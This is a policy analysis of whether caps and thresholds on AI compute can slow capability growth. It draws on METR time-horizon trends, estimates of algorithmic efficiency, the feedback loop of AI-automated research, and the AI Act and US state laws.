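The table applies the model to a doubling time of four months, close to METR's figure for AI models since 2023. It shows how long the best time horizon would take to grow from 16 hours to a working month (167 hours). Two rows separate training from experiments, which the model allows before the third step of the derivation.

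| What the law does | Fall in horizon growth | Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| Halves the growth of training compute only | 26% | 5.4 months | 18 months |
| Halves the growth of all R&D compute | 50% | 8 months | 27 months |
| Freezes training compute but leaves experiments alone | 51% | 8.2 months | 28 months |

On these figures, capping training runs at their current size would slow capability growth about as much as halving the growth of all research compute. Progress would continue because researchers would keep finding better methods. If a law also froze experimental compute, progress would still continue but would slow further each year.

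The table may understate the effect of a cap. Large experiments are training runs too, so a strict cap would restrict some of them. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that some improvements in methods help only in larger training runs, and a cap would rule out those runs.

A company that is short of money has less to spend on everything, while a company under a legal cap on training compute still has the money it would have spent on larger runs. It can use that money to hire researchers, buy better data or run more small experiments. A legal limit on the growth of training compute would therefore probably slow progress less than an equally large slowdown caused by a lack of money. A cap on total R&D compute would leave fewer of these alternatives, but inspectors would have to monitor all of a company's research instead of a few very large runs.

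### GPT-5 and smaller training runs

OpenAI's GPT-5 seems to contradict the idea that capability depends on compute. Earlier generations of GPT each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. But GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still did better on many useful tasks, including coding.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in where extra compute was most useful. Developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The methods behind reasoning models made post-training far more productive. In Epoch's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2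 million of post-training performs equally well. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and its competitors were catching up.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, a rate that amounts to more than fiftyfold over that period, but those runs often didn't produce the best models.

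A cap on training compute set at the level of GPT-4.5 would have allowed GPT-5, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to control capability by limiting the size of training runs alone. But GPT-5 is poor evidence that compute doesn't matter. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. The saving in training compute was also partly a one-off, because post-training had started from so little compute. Epoch expected training compute to start growing again and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't easily check such predictions, because developers have published little about training compute since 2024.

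The episode also weakens Whitfill and colleagues' derivation, which assumes that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. In this case they didn't. In an appendix, they suggest that the result would still hold if developers divided their compute roughly in line with what each use contributes. With their estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, that would mean an almost even split between training and experiments, yet elsewhere they assume that training takes a tenth. The two kinds of compute may still grow at similar rates over a few years, but the model is a poor guide to any single year or AI system.

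### If something else has sped up

Whitfill and colleagues inferred from the constant growth rate of time horizons that γ was constant. METR's later estimates show horizons growing faster since 2023, and faster still since 2024. If compute growth did not also speed up, some other source of progress must have, and slower compute growth might not affect that source.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that compute still produces one doubling of the horizon every seven months, as in the original trend, and that a new source independent of compute accounts for the rest of the growth. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon doubles three times a year, and compute is responsible for about 1.7 of those doublings. If a law halves the growth of compute, about 2.1 doublings a year remain, or one every 5.6 months. Going from 16 to 167 hours then takes 19 months. The law still delays this by more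 than five months, but that is much less than the 13.5-month delay that strict proportionality gives.

METR's study of Anthropic offers some evidence that the use of AI in research is a new source of progress. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to this use of AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

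The headline figure for the acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but experiments take up most of a developer's research compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves AI directly responsible for 44% of the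 acceleration. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half and concludes that the evidence favours laws that restrict R&D compute.

An incentive to buy compute does not show that Anthropic obtained enough of it, especially when chips are scarce. Some experiments were also worth running only because AI had made researchers faster, and whether AI or compute gets the credit for them is partly a question of wording. Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is the useful one for a lawmaker, though, because a limit on R&D compute would prevent those experiments regardless of why they were worth running.

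### Human and artificial researchers

In the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, better methods come only from experiments, so adding researchers has no effect. In an appendix, they instead assume that researchers contribute about two-thirds and compute one-third. If compute growth halved while OpenAI kept expanding its staff by 60% a year, horizons would then grow about 45% more slowly, compared with 50% in the main model. This implies that if compute stopped growing, progress would continue at about a tenth of its current pace.

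Compute matters less when research labour grows faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year. If staff tripled each year, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of horizons by somewhat less than 40%. If AI did so much of the work that the effective number of researchers rose tenfold a year, the slowdown would be about 30%.

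Anthropic's published figures suggest that AI already does a good deal of the company's research. Anthropic rates the work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4, its model Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude was at AL4 for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated closely in more than 90% of the work, and reached AL5 in none of it. These figures don't measure how much faster the work goes.

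### Could AI research sustain itself?

Some researchers expect a feedback loop in which AI improves the methods for building AI, and the better AI improves them faster still. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how systems that could handle the whole cycle of AI development might set off extremely rapid progress. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that compute always limits the search for better methods. If the loop became strong enough, capability could accelerate even under a law that kept compute constant. The argument that regulation is futile would then be much stronger when applied to limits on compute growth.

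Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the loop would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if capability grows faster and faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Whether this happens depends on the product of three numbers:

- how much a 1% increase in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency;
- how much research effort rises when the best model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI);
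- how many ECI points a given rise in algorithmic efficiency adds.

The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of the three numbers is greater than 1. They put the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They use 6.5 for the third, which means that ten times the effective compute adds about 15 points to the index. The second number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, one extra point on the index produces 15% more research effort, which produces about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which adds about one more point.

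To estimate how close AI has come to the threshold, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. By 2026, Anthropic's technical staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

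At 9%, one extra point leads to about 0.6 of a point, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about two and a half points including the first. A loop of this strength makes progress considerably faster, but it still needs growth in compute and staff to keep going. If all the outside inputs grew half as fast, progress would eventually settle at half its former speed. Whitfill and colleagues found the same proportionality using a different method. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal without making a compute limit futile.

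The 9% figure is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and it is for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in one of the estimates they cite, the threshold falls to about 7% and the condition is already met. If research inputs have recently grown faster than threefold a year, the threshold rises. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is increasing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

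Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it falls short by less than a factor of two. Doubts about the gains that staff report from using AI could explain a difference this large between the estimates. In a METR survey, technical workers put their productivity gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times. If 1.4 were the right figure for Anthropic, the loop would have to be about seven times stronger.

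Naam's main evidence is OpenAI's record of its own research tasks. Without human help, OpenAI's models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and that length hardly changed in the first seven months of 2026. This is good evidence that AI won't soon do research alone, but weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, because AI can speed up research while people supervise it. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff described this kind of speedup to METR. Naam also argued in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's November report contradicts this for at least one company.

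A better reason for doubt is that some gains from automated research run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the code that runs calculations on a chip. If it already uses half of the chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. AI may therefore speed up one part of AI development only until another part limits overall progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who also find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last.

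In the same post, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the opposite. He compares AI research to mathematics, where AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but has since solved famous problems. The comparison is somewhat apt for writing and improving code, but a mathematician can check a proof without training anything. AI researchers usually have to train large models to find out whether a new method works on them.

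### What a law could still reach

If the loop did become self-sustaining, limiting the growth of compute would no longer be enough, but the AI systems doing the research would still need compute to run. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at any one time. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by its internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A government that reduced the total compute available for research would reduce both the number of these agents and the number of experiments they could run. A cap on the size of a training run would not directly affect either.

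A law could also lengthen each round of improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected the length of these rounds, and that growth towards a vertical line on the chart is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Suppose developers need four months to build a model good enough to help build the next one, and a compulsory safety review adds two months. They would then complete two rounds a year instead of three. If each round brings the same proportional gain, capability would grow a third more slowly.

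Such a review would have to happen before a company used the model in its own research. The models that METR linked to Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and three of them finished training between July and October 2026. A law that applied only to public releases would not affect the loop.

Governments know little about what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how much of their research AI performs and how they allocate compute. Anthropic also wrote that it would expect its own numbers to change if developers coordinated on a slower pace. But publication is voluntary, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. Lawmakers would need the power to require these figures before they could limit R&D compute or know whether AI research was close to sustaining itself.

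## How long a limit holds when costs fall and lawmaking is slow

Suppose lawmakers got those figures and set a limit on compute. Some opponents of regulation argue that the limit would soon stop mattering, because developers need less compute every year to reach the same capability. Others argue that technology changes faster than lawmakers can rewrite the law.

Qureshi (2024) makes the argument from falling costs most plainly in *Compounding Intelligence*, a study for the free-market Mercatus Center at George Mason University. He writes that attempts to curb AI development "would be futile", because chips would get faster and open-weight models would improve anyway. He thinks a graduate student with an ordinary university computer cluster could eventually train a human-level AI. That may well be true, but it is consistent with a limit lasting either two years or twenty.

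### The lifetime of a compute cap

Suppose that a capability takes k times as much compute today as a cap allows, and that better methods divide the compute it takes by a every year. After t years it takes k/aᵗ times the cap. Developers can reach it legally once that ratio falls to 1, which happens after

T = ln k / ln a

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the capability takes ten times the cap and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, T is about 2.1 years.

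Published estimates of *a* vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 3, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) at about 6. The highest estimates, 16 or 60 depending on how the data are averaged, come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt to work on superintelligence.

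| Yearly gain in efficiency | Estimate | Capability takes 10 times the cap | Capability takes 100 times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted mean | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

A cap would delay a capability by less than these lifetimes, because the capability would have taken some time to arrive without one. If training compute kept growing about 4.5-fold a year and efficiency tripled each year, developers starting at the cap's level would need about 0.9 years without a cap to reach a capability that takes ten times as much compute. With the cap, they would need 2.1 years, so the delay would be 1.2 years. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, the delay would be seven months, and if it grew 60-fold, less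 than two months.

A government can extend the life of a cap by lowering it. If it divides the cap by c every year, the formula becomes T = ln k / (ln a − ln c). If efficiency rises sixfold a year, halving the cap every year would keep a capability that takes ten times the original cap out of reach for 2.1 years instead of 1.3. If the government lowered the cap as fast as efficiency rose, the capability would stay out of reach indefinitely.

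In practice, regulators couldn't keep lowering the cap for long. At a threefold gain each year, they would have to lower it 59,000-fold over ten years. A cap that began at 10²⁵ FLOP would end at about 1.7 × 10²⁰, which a single AI chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second could reach in five days. Inspectors would have to watch almost every such chip in the world. So Qureshi is probably right that a cap alone couldn't prevent a capability permanently.

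His graduate student would still have to wait. A hundred chips of that speed perform about 3 × 10²³ operations in three months. A capability that takes 10²⁶ today needs about 320 times as much, so the wait is a little over five years if efficiency triples each year and a little over three if it grows sixfold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, which would cut the waits to about four years and just under three. Cheaper hardware doesn't raise a legal cap written in FLOP, but it lets more people afford illegal training runs. The paper concludes that inspectors would need to monitor more and more compute over time, or monitor a great deal from the start.

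### What the estimates measure

Ho and colleagues (2024) studied about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, measuring each by how well it predicted ordinary text. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each piece of data becomes more effective every year. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, a cap on compute would keep a capability that now takes ten times the cap out of reach for 1.4 to 3.9 years. The estimate leaves out everything developers do after pre-training, which has since become much more important.

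The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues uses the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it measures performance on benchmarks. The researchers first estimated how much capability rises with compute alone, using three families of Meta's Llama models, and then attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods and data. The estimates varied widely between families, and the plausible yearly gain in efficiency ranges from a factor of 1, meaning no gain, to a factor of 50. A cap set at a tenth of the compute a capability requires could therefore block that capability for as little as seven months or permanently.

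MIRI's researcher used a simpler method, with models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher found the least training compute anyone had yet used to reach that score, and measured how fast this minimum fell. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* lists rates from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, depending on the score, and a method that can produce a rate as high as 30,000 is fragile. A critic in the comments suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Without them, the weighted mean of the rates fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but remained doubtful in general, yet still predicted that reaching one particular score would take about a thirteenth of the compute a year later. The researcher expected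 a gain of 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The two figures from MIRI describe catch-up, which is how quickly the cost of reproducing a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Catching up is easier than leading because followers know the capability is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. If a cap applied worldwide and nobody had yet built the capability, there would be no leader to copy, so the estimates of 16 and 60 would not apply. They are more relevant when a country limits its own developers while others continue, or when a law comes after the capability has been built.

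In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a co-author of the 2024 paper reviews these and other estimates and guesses that efficiency, including gains from post-training, grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The co-author also concedes that the 2024 paper assumed that all developers' methods were equally good at any given date, which could have made its estimated rate far too high. The estimates are also less independent than they look, because Epoch AI researchers produced several of them and MIRI's researcher relied on Epoch's figures for training compute.

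### Gains that depend on scale

Both papers led by Ho treat a better method as saving the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this on small models of two designs, the transformer and the LSTM. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, underlies today's language models. The LSTM was the standard design before it. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

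The researchers extended this trend to the large training runs of 2023 and estimated that switching to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. The better balance between data and model size that DeepMind found with Chinchilla cut it by a further factor of 3.7. All the other improvements the researchers counted between 2012 and 2023 cut it by only about 2.6. The combined reduction is a factor of 3,360, compared with the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the same years. For very small training runs, it was perhaps 20.

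Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from developers using two inventions at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. If they are right, the value of *a* would be lower under a cap than any measured while compute was growing, and the cap would last longer than the table suggests.

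Their result doesn't make a cap reliable, though. Under a cap set at today's level, developers would keep every advantage the transformer has at that level and lose only the further advantage of going larger. If they then made only small improvements, at the rate of 2.6-fold in eleven years, a capability that needs ten times the cap would take more than 25 years to come within reach. A single new design that was as large an advance as the transformer would immediately bring even a capability that needs a hundred times the cap within reach. A formula that assumes a steady yearly gain is therefore a poor guide to how long the cap would hold, which could be decades or only until someone publishes such a design.

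The same researchers point out that a method which pays off only at large scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, so a limit on compute would make such methods harder to discover. This matters less for a cap than it may seem, because a method whose benefits appear only above the cap can't help anyone reach the forbidden capability below it. A limit that covered experiments as well as final training runs would matter more, because it would lower a, the yearly gain. If a fell from 6 to about 2.4, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, T would double. Automated research would raise a and shorten T.

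There are good reasons not to rely heavily on Gundlach's findings. The largest model in the comparison had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the researchers extrapolated their results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. They also ran no experiments on better training data, which may explain much of the progress. An early case of distillation produced a model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities for 3% of the compute. Developers could still make gains like this under a cap, as long as a larger model existed to learn from. Epoch AI adds that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

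### Who gains when costs fall

Falling costs help leading AI companies as well as those behind them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, where a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. It also describes a performance effect, where a given budget buys more performance. If a small company can now copy last year's best model for a tenth of the price, a large one can spend what it spent last year on a better model.

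Pilz and colleagues infer that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first at the companies that spend most on compute and reach everyone else later. Governments could use that time to prepare defences, for example by having the leading models used to find security flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. On this view, overseeing a few large developers addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time. Pilz and colleagues accept that the leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a natural ceiling, and that in some fields, possibly including biotechnology, better models may help attackers far more than defenders.

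The reply is a better defence of compute thresholds than of caps. A threshold only adds legal duties for developers above it, so the leaders can keep growing and stay ahead. A cap stops them from using more compute in their training runs, so smaller developers catch up with them at the limit. The cap delays the forbidden capability, but when better methods bring it below the limit, several companies may reach it at about the same time, with much less warning than there would have been with a single leader.

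The faster costs fall, the less notice governments get. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) assumes that any expensive capability will be about ten times cheaper within roughly twelve months. He bases this on efficiency gains of about 400% a year, plus cheaper compute. If 400% means a fivefold improvement and hardware adds 1.3-fold, costs fall 6.5-fold a year and a tenfold fall takes about 15 months, which is roughly in line with his estimate.

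Most measured declines in the cost of training are slower than tenfold a year. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. In these examples, a tenfold fall takes about two years. MIRI's estimates for more recent models imply ten months or less.

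The price of using a model has fallen faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and others, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, which fits Ball's assumption fairly well. But some of that fall came from competition between sellers and from cheaper hardware. After removing both effects, the researchers estimated that better algorithms accounted for about a threefold fall each year, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes. Someone who uses prices to predict how long a cap on training will last will therefore probably underestimate it.

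### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can use the model without paying to train it, and Pilz and colleagues describe the resulting spread as irreversible. A cap can therefore keep a capability from a government's own citizens only until a foreign developer publishes the parameters of a model that has it.

This could happen quickly. Late in 2024, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it used its Capabilities Index to estimate an average lag of about three months. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, with less training compute. The true lag is probably longer than three months, because developers can tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks without making it equally good at other work.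 But even a one-year lag would be shorter than some of the lifetimes in the table.

This lag is a serious problem for a national cap, and it is the best evidence for Qureshi's claim that open models would keep improving whatever the United States did. It is weaker evidence about a limit that covered the leading developers everywhere. The lag shows how far open models trail a frontier that keeps advancing, and their developers learn from that frontier through distillation and published research. Nobody has measured how fast open models would improve if the frontier stopped advancing.

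Open-weight models are also hard to supervise after release. Ball notes that their developers often can't monitor use, and that others can remove the safeguards with very little compute. In 2025 he thought the benefits of publishing frontier models probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change with later models.

### The pacing problem

Writers on technology law call the gap between fast technology and slow legislation the pacing problem. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) credits the idea to Larry Downes, who argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while law changes in small steps. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, developed the idea in 2011. He argued that the gap exists because legislators write statutes assuming that technology will stay roughly as it is, and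 because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who thinks people should be free to try new technologies without permission, has used the pacing problem to argue for flexible guidance and industry standards over formal rules.

David Collingridge described a related difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in the early 1980s. The harms of a technology are hard to foresee until many people use it, so a legislature that acts early may regulate the wrong thing. If it waits until the harms are clear, the technology may be entrenched and hard to change.

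In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws the strongest conclusion, arguing that legislatures should mostly leave new technology alone. Making or changing a regulation in the United States has become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid it, so detailed rules go out of date and are not updated. He would rely on general law, such as liability for harm and the rules against fraud, which applies to new machines even if no one foresaw them.

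Dickinson has a point about detailed rules. But liability usually begins after someone has been harmed, and it may be little use if the harm is very large or if nobody can identify who caused it. He also warns that early regulation can lock in designs, stifle experiments and protect established companies, so he assumes that such regulation has an effect.

Regulation can change quickly even when legislation is slow. A legislature may take years to set up a central bank and define its purpose, but the bank can then change interest rates every few weeks. Whether a law on AI keeps up depends largely on how much of it officials can change without going back to the legislature.

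### The European timetable

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of the pacing problem because it took years to take effect. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. At METR's long-run rate, the time horizon of the best AI models doubled at least seven times between the proposal and the start of those duties.

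The original proposal also had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, mostly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and agreed on them about a year later. This supports both sides, because the first draft missed what became, within two years, the most important kind of AI, but legislators noticed and changed the draft before passing it.

The Union has also moved quickly when it wanted to. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they took effect in July 2026, about eight months later, and postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Ojanen and colleagues attribute this loosening of the rules to growing geopolitical competition. The delay to these duties came from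 politics rather than slow lawmaking.

### A threshold that drifts both ways

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. As developers use more compute over time, more models exceed a threshold like this, including models that are no longer near the frontier. But better methods can also let developers train capable models with too little compute to reach it.

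Europe's compute threshold now covers many more models than it did at first, and at least one highly capable model falls below it. When negotiators chose the number in 2023, only a few models, such as GPT-4, exceeded it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. Ball objects that a fixed threshold will in time burden small companies that can't afford to comply. In September 2025, less than two months after the duties began, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose training took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the compute at which the European presumption begins. The dataset used in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* places the model in the highest band of capability.

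Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, had predicted problems of this kind in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Small recent models often outperform much larger old ones, and better data or more compute when a model is used can improve its abilities without adding to the training compute that a threshold measures. She proposed that thresholds be adjusted as the field changes, for instance by covering a fixed share of each year's models, and that regulators combine compute with other indicators of risk.

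Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, focused more on the legal text. He expected the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it is the only clear line officials have. The Act refers to "models", but agents and other systems built from models may become the greater danger. He also doubted that the threshold would capture reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to later training and to longer thinking when used. He asked whether GPT-3 or even GPT-2 would count as a general-purpose model.

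The Commission answered some of Caputo's criticism in guidelines it published in July 2025. A model that generates text generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, a threshold that includes GPT-3 but not GPT-2. The total includes compute for post-training and for generating synthetic training data, but not for running the finished model, so part of the criticism remains. But the Commission clarified the threshold within months of Caputo's article, without a new statute.

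Article 51 also lets the Commission decide that a model below the compute threshold has equally high-impact capabilities, so a model like DeepSeek's can still come under the duties. Caputo worries that this works only while a few well-known companies produce all the important models. With many developers and no clear line, officials might not know where to look.

### California and New York

Politics has affected American thresholds more than technical change has. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. When Qureshi wrote in July 2024, no publicly known model had exceeded that threshold. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before anyone could find out how well the threshold would hold up over time.

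Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a law for frontier models in September 2024, objecting partly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The state passed SB 53 between January and September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to disclose certain safety information and report serious incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

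California took a year to bring SB 53 from introduction into force. That is faster than the European Union, but longer than some estimates of how long a capability takes to become ten times cheaper to train. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used about a 26th of the compute at which the Californian duties begin, so a law meant to control every model that capable would already have failed. The threshold has held up better for SB 53's main purpose, which is to make the leading companies more careful and more open, because those companies still train the largest models. The revenue condition also addresses part of Ball's complaint, since a small company that crosses the compute threshold escapes the heaviest duties.

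The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 addressed distillation, one source of falling costs. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A definition like this still applies when a developer copies a capability into a new model, at least if the developer is within reach of the law and admits where the training data came from.

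### Rules that can keep up

The simplest remedy for an ageing threshold is to let regulators change it. The European Commission can amend the number in Article 51 without a new statute. In California, a state agency can only recommend changes to the legislature, starting in 2027, so the threshold there will probably change more slowly. But even a regulator with full powers must choose between raising the threshold to exempt small companies whose models are no longer near the frontier and lowering it to cover cheap models that have become dangerous. A single threshold cannot do both if frontier models use increasing amounts of compute while cheap imitations need less.

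Duties that depend on what a model can do avoid this problem, which is why Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he would have preferred them. However, officials can test a model only if they know it exists, and usually only after its developer has trained it. Compute is still useful as an inexpensive first filter for deciding which models to test. The threshold can be low enough to include many harmless models as long as crossing it triggers only a test, not expensive duties.

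Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. He points out that developers now update their models almost weekly and may soon train them continuously, so it is no longer clear what counts as a single model. A rule for companies could cover their security and research practices and all their models, including those used only internally, such as the unreleased models that METR linked to faster progress at Anthropic. It would be less effective for newcomers, and it would not affect a foreign laboratory that publishes its models and has no business in the country.

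Ball proposes that private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, do the checking. Joining would be voluntary, and developers who met a body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Several bodies would compete, so that standards could change faster than an agency's rules, but developers might choose the most lenient body. Ball includes safeguards against this, though the scheme would still depend on the government being willing to withdraw its authorisation from a popular body.

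Caputo emphasizes transparency more, and would have regulators monitor the size of training runs, data, the compute that models use when running, and new methods. Audits could supply much of this information, and they stay useful longer than a number in a statute because auditors can ask about whatever matters that year. But they depend on access, and in a voluntary audit, such as METR's at Anthropic, the auditor cannot require publication.

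Ojanen and colleagues surveyed experts on European policy, including policymakers and academics, in two rounds in mid-2024. Respondents broadly agreed that whether AI regulation stays relevant will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical details. Only 29 of the 203 people invited responded, almost none of them from industry, and some worked for the institutions that wrote the Act. But the European experience so far fits what they said. The Commission can already change the threshold and designate models that fall below it, so how long the Act keeps up with AI depends heavily on whether the Commission hires enough people who understand the technology and lets them use those powers.

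## Earlier technologies that governments tried to hold back

Europe's AI Act is too new to show whether it will change how developers build AI, but older technologies have longer records. Barnett and colleagues cite some of them to argue that governments can restrain technologies that have good substitutes, as nuclear power does, or that pay off slowly, as human cloning does, but not technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage.

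### Printing presses and cotton mills

Barnett and colleagues give four examples of governments failing to hold back a technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but Protestantism kept growing. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried and failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. Many countries have built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to stop them.

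The monarchs wanted presses that printed what they approved of, so their licences regulated how presses were used. Their failure to stop Protestantism doesn't show that keeping presses out was impossible. In the Ottoman Empire, the first Muslim printer of books in Turkish set up his press in the 1720s, more than 250 years after Gutenberg's Bible. Historians disagree about how much of this delay was due to official restrictions and how much to a lack of demand, but a very useful invention could evidently take a long time to spread.

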